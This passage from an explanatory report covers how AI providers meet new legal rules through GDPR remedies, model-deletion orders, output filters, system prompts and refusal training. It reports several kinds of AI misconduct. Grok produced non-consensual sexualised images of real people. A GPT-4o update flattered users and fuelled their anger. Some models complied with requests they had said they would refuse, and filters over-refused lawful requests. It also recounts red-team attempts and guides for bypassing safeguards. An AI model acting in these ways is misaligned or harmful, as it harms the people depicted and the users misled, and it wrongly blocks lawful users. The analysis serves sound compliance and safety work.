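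The Board also says that if a company trained a model unlawfully, authorities may fine it or temporarily restrict the processing. They may also order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such order must be proportionate, and an authority may consider whether the company can fix the problem in another way, such as by retraining.

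However, if the company makes the model truly anonymous after training it unlawfully, the Board says that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation and that the earlier breach should not make that operation unlawful. The company can still be fined for the training. In the Board's view, then, the model's future depends more on what its weights contain now than on how the company made them. The Board's Opinion guides national authorities but does not bind the Court of Justice.

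### Is blocking a false statement the same as correcting it?

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. OpenAI said it could block information in response to certain prompts, such as the person's name, but this would block everything about them.

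A company can correct a person's birthday in an ordinary database by overwriting the wrong date, but a language model may contain no wrong date to overwrite. If the birthday is not in the training data, the model can produce a plausible guess, and a different one the next time. Removing the person's data from the training set would not help and might make the guesses worse. Correction requires the true date, which neither suppression nor removal provides. The provider could supply it when the request is made, for example through a web search, or try to edit the association in the weights.

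One regulator has accepted erasure as a substitute for correction. In April 2023, after temporarily blocking ChatGPT in Italy, the Italian data protection authority told OpenAI to let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI introduced an erasure procedure and said it could not yet correct errors. The authority then allowed the service to return. That decision covered one service at an early stage, and Article 16 of the GDPR contains no exception for technical difficulty. But Article 5 requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, so OpenAI can argue that blocking inaccurate outputs is a reasonable step.

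Whether blocking would satisfy someone depends on the mistake. A second noyb complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man whom ChatGPT had falsely called the murderer of two of his sons, while getting details about his family and home town right. He would probably rather have the chatbot refuse to discuss him than repeat the story. A politician whose birthday the chatbot gets wrong loses more from a block on their name, because it also hides their career and public statements from users. The block may also affect other people with the same name.

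noyb wanted more than a block in the Norwegian case. By the time it complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story in answer to questions about the man. noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model, and asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. If the authority adopted the Hamburg view, the change in outputs would be enough. Under the Board's approach, it would first have to establish whether the model contained personal data about him.

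### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than most European authorities. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept photographs after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

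Under that wording, a company would have to delete a model trained on a single user's face, even if nobody could recover the face from the weights. Neither a filter nor an edit that only makes the data harder to extract would satisfy such an order. The company can build a replacement, but it has to leave out the forbidden data from the start.

The FTC used the same remedy in several later settlements. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built with data its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models derived from customers' pictures, after its face recognition system wrongly identified people as likely shoplifters.

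These cases are a limited guide to what would happen to a large generative model. The companies agreed to the orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose them without their consent. The models were also specialised and cheaper to replace than a general chatbot that thousands of businesses rely on. In a contested case, an American judge might well consider whether a smaller remedy than the Everalbum wording allows would protect the people affected.

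Private copyright settlements have often been less strict about models. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers in the Bartz case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The judge had ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not to destroy or retrain any model. It did not release Anthropic from claims about infringing outputs.

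Some music settlements went further and led to plans for new models. When Warner Music Group settled with Suno in November 2025, the companies announced that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. A month earlier, Universal Music Group had settled with Udio, another music generator. As a temporary measure, Udio kept its existing service running with filters and without downloads while it prepared a new service trained on licensed music. The record companies could negotiate for new models because the developers also needed their permission for future products. This gave them more influence than a court order about past infringement might have.

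The table shows what each kind of rule requires. In the third column, "removal" has its strict sense. A provider may be able to make a memorised lyric unrecoverable without removing it in that sense, and the Munich judgments do not rule this out.

| Kind of rule | What suppression can satisfy | What needs removal | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain outputs, such as intimate images | The whole rule, if the safeguards are good enough | Nothing | How reliable the safeguards must be |
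| Duty to mark outputs | Nothing, as the provider has to add a mark | Nothing | How robust the mark must be |
| Copyright in outputs | Future infringing outputs | Nothing | How closely an answer may follow a press article |
| Copyright in works that the weights have memorised | Outputs only, according to the Munich court | Possibly nothing, if the provider makes the work unrecoverable or buys a licence | Whether weights are a copy, pending appeals in Germany and England, with no settled answer in the US or from the EU Court of Justice |
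| GDPR right to erasure | Disclosure of the person's data in outputs | The person's influence on the weights, if Article 17 extends that far | Whether a given model contains personal data, and whether making it anonymous is enough |
| GDPR right to correction | An end to the false statement, but not a true one in its place | Nothing, as removal does not supply the correct fact | Whether a provider may block when it cannot correct |
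| Order to delete models built with unlawful data | Nothing | Everything the order covers, usually through a new model | Whether a court would impose this on a large general model |

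## How quickly and reliably can filters enforce a new rule?

Filters are among the safeguards in Recital 12 of the EU's 2026 amendment, and providers usually change them first when a law forbids certain outputs. How soon a filter can apply the new rule depends on whether engineers have to train it on examples or can give it a written policy.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Training a filter takes thousands of labelled examples, and a provider may have hardly any just after a law changes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses language models to write such examples.

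Engineers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Other software creates more examples from these by translating them, rewording them and adding known tricks for getting round safeguards.

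The engineers train two classifiers on examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules, mixed with ordinary harmless requests. One checks the user's request. The other updates its score of the answer after each word or part of a word the model writes, so the system can stop the answer mid-sentence. When the rule changes, the engineers edit the constitution, generate new examples and train again. This replaces most of the work of collecting and labelling examples with computing time. The method would be hard to use for child sexual abuse material, since in many countries a provider would commit a crime by generating the example pictures.

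Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filters and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one in an estimated 4,700 hours of attempts. But the system also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product.

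For the next version, the engineers greatly extended the list of allowed content and adjusted the scores at which the classifiers block content. With the chemical weapons constitution, the system stopped 95% of attempts to bypass the safeguards, compared with 14% for a model with only its own refusal training. The system raised the refusal rate in 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so users asking lawful questions close to the forbidden subject were wrongly blocked most often.

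*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of this design. Testers had learned to disguise harmful requests so that classifiers checking the question and the answer separately flagged neither. The new system checks them together, which took about 50% more computation until the engineers split the work into two stages. The first stage is a "probe", a small calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, and only the exchanges it flags go to a separate language model.

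In a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system marked 0.05% of requests for refusal. The system added 3.5% as much computing as the earlier classifiers had. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, traces the same arrangement to a 2001 program for finding objects in pictures, in which a first check that took little computing discarded most of the irrelevant material.

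A provider is unlikely to reach 0.05% in the first week of a new law, since Anthropic reached that figure only after several rounds of work on one narrow subject. The probe also depends on one model's internal numbers, so a provider would presumably have to train another for each version still in service, including old ones that business customers have kept.

### Giving the policy to a reasoning model

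With a policy-reading model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, engineers can skip the training and supply the written policy with each item the model checks. If a decision is wrong, an engineer can read the model's reasoning, find the sentence in the policy that caused the error, reword it and rerun the case a minute later.

This works because OpenAI had already trained the model to apply policies in general. When training its internal version, Safety Reasoner, OpenAI rewarded the model for labels that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says it can now update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. The public model reads only text, so it can check a request for a picture but not the picture itself. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check outputs from its image generator and its video generator, Sora 2.

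The main drawback is the amount of computing required. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all the computing. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines, and sometimes lets the user see an answer while the check is still running. That may be acceptable for a company's own rules, but a legal ban can be violated even if a prohibited picture appears for only three seconds.

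OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often the models applied several policies correctly at once. The larger public model did so for 46.3% of the test items and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. One wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong, so these figures are lower than the models' accuracy on individual labels. For example, a model that gets each of five independent labels right 86% of the time gets all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reads the policy.

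Many other filters are language models with a fixed list of harm categories. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small policy-reading model, notes that these filters need retraining to handle a new category. *SafePro* (2026) compared the two types on unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, given a policy written for the test, recognised 50.5% of the unsafe instructions, while Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, recognised 10.9%.

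A provider can also use both designs in turn. A policy-reading model could enforce the rule from the first day, and people could correct its decisions and use them to train a faster classifier. This makes more sense for a rule that will stay the same for a year than for one that a regulator is still revising.

### How well do models follow an unfamiliar policy?

A new statute may define its terms differently from every policy in a model's training data. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, which averaged 16 to 33 rules each. The model had to list exactly the rules that a conversation broke, usually five to seven. The table shows how often it got the whole list right.

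| Type of policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that apply independently | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and extra conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Such rules rewritten with invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

A filter that only has to block or allow would make fewer mistakes, since it can pick the wrong rule and still reach the right decision. But the drop in the second row matters for legal rules because they have many exceptions. The EU ban on intimate images, for example, has exceptions for consent and harmless edits. The smaller model did much better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related exceptions. A provider would therefore benefit from breaking a statute into separate questions, although each question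 requires more computation.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models often reacted to a keyword even when the speaker was quoting or rejecting the statement. The models also applied exceptions when a phrase only resembled the required condition. Under the EU ban, a filter with this fault might treat the word "consent" anywhere in a request as permission.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with images. It paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases, and nearly every image was allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. A medical education service might permit a photograph of a naked patient, while a children's service would block it. People judged 88% to 90% of the cases correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 74%, GPT-5.4 scored 68%, and Meta's specialised filter Llama Guard 4 scored 51%, about the same as chance.

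The researchers then trained their own filter to follow changing policies, using matched pairs in which the picture stayed the same but the policy changed. It took about 0.16 seconds per decision, compared with one second for GPT-5.4 and six for Gemini. It judged 86% of cases correctly under the kinds of policy it had trained on, but only 70% under policies that were new to it. The test policies were short, structured English texts, which are easier to apply than a statute. Newer general models may do better than those in either test.

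*Case as Judge* (2026) points out that minor changes to a policy's wording can also alter decisions about content they were never meant to affect. A lawyer who tidies up one paragraph could unintentionally unblock something covered by another. The paper instead proposes using a library of labeled past cases. When new content arrives, the system finds past cases, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote to block or allow it. To apply a new rule, the provider relabels the relevant cases without changing the software. This should make decisions more stable, but it presumably works badly for content that resembles nothing in the library.

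### Why can most blocks be mistakes?

Suppose an image service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are for something the law prohibits. Its filter catches 99% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful ones.

The filter stops 990 prohibited requests and misses 10. It also blocks 49,995 lawful requests. Only 990 of its 50,985 blocks, about 2%, are correct.

This happens because there are 9,999 lawful requests for every prohibited one, so even a low error rate on the lawful ones produces far more wrongful blocks than there are prohibited requests. If a craze made 1 request in 100 prohibited, about two thirds of the same filter's blocks would be correct, but it would miss 1,000 prohibited requests a day instead of 10.

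Suppose the provider adds a slower, more careful check for everything the first filter flags. Of the requests it receives, this check confirms as prohibited 98% of those that are prohibited and 2% of those that are lawful.

| Result per day | First filter alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests stopped | 990 | 970 |
| Prohibited requests missed | 10 | 30 |
| Lawful requests blocked | 49,995 | 1,000 |
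| Share of blocks that are correct | 2% | 49% |

The second check examines only about 51,000 requests, or half a percent of the traffic, so the provider can afford to use a reasoning model. The second check also makes human review practical. Reviewing every blocked request at 30 seconds each would take about 425 hours a day with the first filter alone and about 16 hours with both.

The second check also lets through 20 more prohibited requests. It can't catch anything the first filter missed, so providers set the first filter to flag generously. Whether this tradeoff is lawful depends on the rule. Under a ban on child sexual abuse material, a provider may prefer 49,995 false blocks to letting those 20 requests through. That many false blocks would be hard to defend under a vague rule about misleading political pictures.

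The improvement also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both have learned to treat breastfeeding photographs as pornography, the second will repeat the first one's error. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

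Even a filter that refuses only 0.05% of requests would make many mistakes if prohibited requests were rare. It would refuse 5,000 of every 10 million requests. If only 1,000 of those 10 million were prohibited, at least 4,000 of the refusals would be false blocks. The provider can find these by reviewing what was blocked, but to find prohibited requests that the filter missed, it also has to sample what was let through.

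### Information that a filter does not have

A more careful check doesn't help when the deciding fact is in neither the request nor the picture. Consent is the clearest example, as with the image editor discussed under the EU ban. A user can falsely claim that the person in the photograph agreed, so the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from that person's own verified account.

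Identity is similarly difficult to check because a lifelike face may belong to a real person or to nobody. A provider could compare each face with a database, but this would find only people in the database, and the provider would have to collect biometric data about people who may never have used its service. Matching faces is more feasible for a short list of people, such as the candidates in an election.

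Age matters most for sexual content. Nobody can reliably tell from a picture whether a person is 17 or 19, and an invented person has no actual age. A filter set cautiously will therefore block sexual pictures of anyone who looks young, including adults.

A filter may also need to account for the user's purpose, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines this problem in the case of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. The same word can be abusive or friendly depending on who uses it, so a filter that blocks it everywhere silences some of the people the policy was meant to protect.

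Other parts of the system can supply some of these facts. An age check at registration indicates the user's age, but not the age of a person in a photograph. A contract with a hospital makes a medical purpose more likely. The provider can give such facts to a policy-reading model along with the content. Without them, the provider must decide in advance whether to block or allow doubtful cases.

### Can a provider apply different rules in different countries?

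A provider usually estimates a user's country from the IP address, sometimes together with billing details or phone settings. The system then applies that country's policy. If the filter is a model that reads a written policy, the provider may only need to store a different text for each country. If it is a trained classifier, the provider may need a different blocking threshold or a separate classifier. The provider also has to test every version, and results from Song and colleagues suggest that many models are bad at allowing a picture under one policy and blocking the same picture under another.

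The estimate of the user's country can be wrong too. Users can route their connections through another country, and API requests may reveal only where a business customer's server is. The law may also depend on where the person in the picture lives, which the user's location does not show. People in other countries can also view a lawfully made picture within seconds of its creation.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has a related complaint about online services in general. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who directs Ofcom's online safety work, wrote that a service that has blocked British users can easily become available to them again. Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a service only while the breach continues, so it cannot seek an order while the block is in place. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for an order in advance.

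A provider can avoid these difficulties by applying the strictest rule everywhere. Few people would object to this for sexual pictures of people who haven't consented. But if the provider applied one country's strict ban on political satire everywhere, that country's legislature would be restricting satire in every other country.

### The emergency changes to Grok

xAI had to make several of these choices within a few weeks. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to make sexualised versions of photographs that other people had posted, some of them showing minors. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* cites a researcher's count of roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and regulators in the UK and the EU opened investigations.

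People could reach Grok's image tools by tagging the public @Grok account in a post, opening a Grok tab inside X, or using Grok's separate website or app. The restrictions did not cover all of these equally.

xAI's first step concerned accounts. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company limited image creation and editing in the week before its main announcement. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* explains that this applied to the @Grok account but not to the separate app. Only paying users could still edit photographs through the account, and X said that they could not put people into revealing clothes. A spokesperson for the British prime minister's office objected that X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

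On Wednesday 14 January, X announced that the @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user, paying or not. X also announced a block on generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. Gizmodo understood the block to cover the account and the tabs inside X, while Campaign Asia reported that it covered all Grok products.

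The next day, Gizmodo could still generate images through the Grok tab with a free account. The separate website produced a picture of Elon Musk, who controls xAI, in a bikini, and would also remove the bikini. A filter's error rate hardly matters if users can reach the same model through a page without the filter. The British online safety charity SWGfL welcomed any step that reduced harm but complained that protection still came only after the abuse had happened.

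Nine journalists then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. They invented situations in which the people in the photographs had not agreed to the editing. In one example quoted by The Independent, a reporter asked Grok to put a friend's sister in a purple bikini and mentioned not having asked her permission. Grok made the picture. A filter normally can't tell whether someone has consented, but this request included that information, so a policy-reading model could have blocked it from the text alone.

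The restrictions had some effect. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that the public account was no longer producing such pictures in the same numbers. This probably reduced the harm considerably, because its pictures appeared in public, often under the victim's own post. But people could still get such pictures from the chatbot.

In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports. People were also publicly sharing guides to getting round the restrictions. A filter on new requests does not remove pictures the service has already stored, so the provider has to find and delete those separately.

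Gizmodo reported in January that Ofcom would continue its investigation despite the new restrictions, and Ofcom gave an update in October (*Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). Oregon also alleges that releasing the tool without good enough protections was itself an unlawful trade practice. Neither case has been decided.

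## Can instructions or further training teach the model a new rule?

A filter can block a prohibited picture, but it doesn't stop the model from generating one. A provider can also change how the model responds, either by writing the new rule into its instructions or by training it further. Neither method erases anything from the weights, so both suit laws about outputs better than laws about stored songs or personal data.

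An instruction is the quickest way to add a rule. In the election example, the provider could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to decline realistic pictures of the listed candidates until the polls close. The line applies from the next request. Once the provider deletes it, the model behaves as it did before, because the weights never changed.

### How often do models obey their instructions?

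The new line may conflict with the provider's other rules, a business customer's instructions or the user's request. Developers therefore train models to obey the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes an early example in which researchers generated compatible and conflicting instructions, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore the lower-ranking instruction when two conflicted.

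This training hasn't worked equally well for every model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system instructions that contradicted the user's. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user. The conflicts were over harmless matters such as formatting and style, so models may behave differently when the system prompt contains a legal ban.

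OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 short conversations. In one, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of the conversations and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations were simple, contained no tricks, and were not weighted by importance, so the figures don't show how often real answers break a rule.

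Models also follow fewer of their instructions as the list grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several tests of this, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) adds a test of five models.

| Test | What the models had to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IFScale | 500 instructions to include particular words in a business report | The best of 20 models followed 68% |
| AgentIF | Long instructions from real AI agents | The best model fully followed fewer than 30% |
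| AdvancedIF | Expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each | GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% |
| SEQUOR | One or more requirements over 50 turns of conversation | Accuracy fell by over 11% with one requirement and over 38% with several |
| Eliav | 80 rules at once on length, wording and paragraphs | No model followed all 80 in any answer |

The last result sounds worse than it is, because even a model that obeys each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time will obey all of them in fewer than 2% of its answers. For a provider adding one legal rule to a long prompt, the chance that the model breaks that rule matters more than the chance that it breaks at least one rule in the prompt.

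That chance probably depends on the kind of rule. Kutomanov cites a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow instructions while doing other work. Compliance hardly fell for prohibitions and fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements to do something at the end of an answer. With a long prompt, a model might therefore be more likely to obey a ban on naming a private person than a duty to end every answer with a notice. Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

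*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out that the system raises no error when a model drops an instruction. The provider therefore finds out only if it checks the outputs.

### Does a more precise instruction help?

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested more carefully written instructions on 13 models. Some system prompts only asked the model to prioritise safety, while others stated exact conditions or added a default for doubtful cases.

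They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones (*d′*) from its general reluctance to refuse (*c*):

*d′* = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower *c* means it refuses more of both.

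The prompts mostly changed *c*, which averaged 0.553 with instructions to answer directly and 0.302 with instructions to refuse harmful requests. If *d′* stays at 2.4, a typical average in the study, switching to the refusal instructions raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4.0% to 6.7%. Since most services receive far more lawful requests than prohibited ones, the increase in wrongful refusals affects many more people than the increase in correct ones.

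Clearer prompts also made models refuse more often without reliably making them better at telling the requests apart. But the evidence on the strongest models is limited, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. The prompts also concerned safety in general. An instruction that supplies a missing fact, such as the names of this year's candidates, should do more to help a model tell requests apart than one that only describes harm in greater detail.

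### How does refusal training work?

To train a refusal into the weights, engineers collect requests that the new law forbids the model to fulfil, and pair each with the response they want. This can be a short refusal template, as in *TAP* (2026), so nobody has to produce the harmful content. Engineers also need lawful requests that resemble the prohibited ones. Without them, a model might learn to refuse any request that mentions a candidate, including one for a drawing of a polling station with the candidate's name on a poster.

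In supervised training, engineers adjust the model's weights to make the desired responses more likely. They can follow this with training based on ratings, in which the model writes answers, people or other software rate them, and the engineers adjust the weights to favour the higher-rated ones. OpenAI uses both steps for its updates.

Engineers have to decide how to weigh a refusal against a helpful answer. *RISA* (2026) describes one solution, Safe RLHF, which uses separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness to train the model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. If the two judgments were combined into a single score, an answer that was very helpful could score well even if it was unlawful.

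Training a model on preferences between answers, as well as on examples, can considerably improve how well it follows instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) trained a small Llama model to follow system prompts better. After training on examples alone, two of the model's five test scores were lower than before. After further training on preferences, all five were well above where they had started.

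The provider then tests the model on new requests, both prohibited and lawful. Searching the answers for phrases like "I can't help" would miss some refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counts an answer as a refusal if it sounds helpful but withholds the information the user asked for.

Asking the model what it would refuse cannot replace these tests. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked four models to state their policies on 45 categories of harm, then sent them requests in each category. The most common contradiction was a model complying with a type of request it had said it would always refuse.

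Even a model that passes testing may fail later, because users will try wordings that were not in the training examples. *TAP* warns of this and recommends keeping safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and appeals.

### Can a model learn to reason from the law itself?

Examples show a model what to refuse without stating the underlying rule. A model that has learned to refuse lifelike nudes of politicians but draw cartoons of them still has to infer that the difference is realism.

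In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method for teaching models the rule as well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that engineers gave written safety policies to a reasoning model that had no safety training and collected the reasoning it produced. They then trained the model on this reasoning without the policy text in the prompt, so that it learned to recall and apply the relevant rules. In a further round, another model that could see the policy scored its answers.

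Later researchers built public collections of such reasoning. One project, Context Reasoner, based its examples on regulatory standards. For a new statute, a provider could therefore start with a written policy and a set of requests, and have models generate most of the training material.

OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution". A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation.

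The method also has a drawback when laws change often, because the model has memorized the old policy and the provider must retrain it on the new one. A filter that reads the rules each time needs only the new text. In *BabelSafe* (2026), such a filter did about equally well on original and newly added rules.

In either case, somebody has to turn the statute into rules for a model. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and asked which of them an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response or action. It could do so for 68% of the obligations in AI developers' own specifications, but only 32% of those in laws on AI transparency, because laws mostly impose duties on companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, so the provider has to work out what the model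 should say and when.

Rhodes and Singer also found that their software tended to drop qualifications when it extracted rules. If that happened to the EU ban on intimate images, the exception for consent could disappear and the model would learn a stricter rule than the legislators wrote. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested language models that rewrote rules for AI systems, and asked people whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Rewrites by a model that was only prompted failed this check, and some were too closely tailored to particular examples. Most models trained for the task passed.

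### Are exact rules or general principles better?

OpenAI recently moved its policy towards principles. According to OpenAI, an earlier version of the Model Spec was meant to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

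*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes most rules as defaults that users and developers can change, but with fixed limits where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions of the Model Spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override now put more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws.

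Principles help when someone finds a gap in a rule. Suppose a user who can't get a picture of a candidate asks the model to write a prompt for another company's image generator. A model that follows only the letter of its instructions might agree. Under the new Spec, models should also follow the spirit of their instructions and not get around a prohibition by delegating the task.

But many legal lines can't be derived from a principle. A model can't work out from the aim of minimising harm that a ban starts 30 days before an election rather than 40. A model that judged by harm alone might refuse a crude cartoon of a politician, which the EU ban on intimate images allows, yet make a lifelike nude of a woman because the user said she would find it funny. An instruction to obey applicable laws doesn't help much either if the law passed after the model was trained, so the provider still has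 to supply the exact rule.

OpenAI made a similar case for explicit rules in March, when it wrote that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It argued that specific guidance makes answers to similar requests more consistent. For a legal rule, that guidance would need borderline examples, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have answers too obvious to teach anything about hard cases. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found hardly any independent guidance for developers on writing model specs.

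OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, then trains the models to match it. That is reasonable for a company's own goals, but a provider that treated a statute the same way could break the law for up to three months.

### Changes the provider did not intend

Both instructions and training can affect behaviour unrelated to the new rule. In Mittal's experiment, a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. A provider that tested only whether the model obeyed the requirement would have missed the drop.

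The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a well-documented case of training going wrong in this way. OpenAI's engineers wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, they added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when tested alone. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

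Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The Model Spec already discouraged this behaviour, but the update passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured flattery.

The update had nothing to do with refusals or a new law, so it doesn't show how often legal updates cause such problems. But refusal training changes the same weights and often the same mixture of rewards. If a provider increases the reward for refusing to make political pictures, the model could also become more evasive about voting procedures. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's general behaviour can now block a release. These tests make updates safer but probably slower, which could make it harder for a company to meet a legal deadline.

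### What happens when a prohibition is lifted?

When a legislature repeals a ban or an election ends, the provider can delete the corresponding instruction in minutes, but a trained refusal stays in the model's weights. No provider appears to have published an account of removing a trained refusal because the law had changed, so the likely difficulties have to be inferred from how the training works.

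Going back to an earlier version is the fastest way. It worked for GPT-4o because the faulty update was only days old, so OpenAI lost little by undoing it. If the ban lasted two years, a model from before the ban would lack two years of improvements and any changes that other laws had required in the meantime.

The provider could instead tell the model in the system prompt that such requests are now allowed. This may partly work, since all 13 models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested were less inclined to refuse when the prompt emphasised answering than when it emphasised refusing. But because prompts shift a model's general readiness to refuse, the instruction might also weaken refusals that the law still requires.

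*RISA* proposes another way to avoid retraining when policies change too often to keep updating the weights. Its software inspects the model's first answer or refusal and corrects it if necessary. This could catch outdated refusals, but it adds a step.

Otherwise the provider has to train the model again, with normal answers to the requests it used to decline and refusals for similar requests that are still prohibited, and then repeat the tests for side effects. If a ban returns with every election, the provider would have to retrain the model twice each time, once to add the ban and once to lift it. A dated instruction is much more practical in that case, perhaps with a filter to catch requests where the model ignores the instruction.

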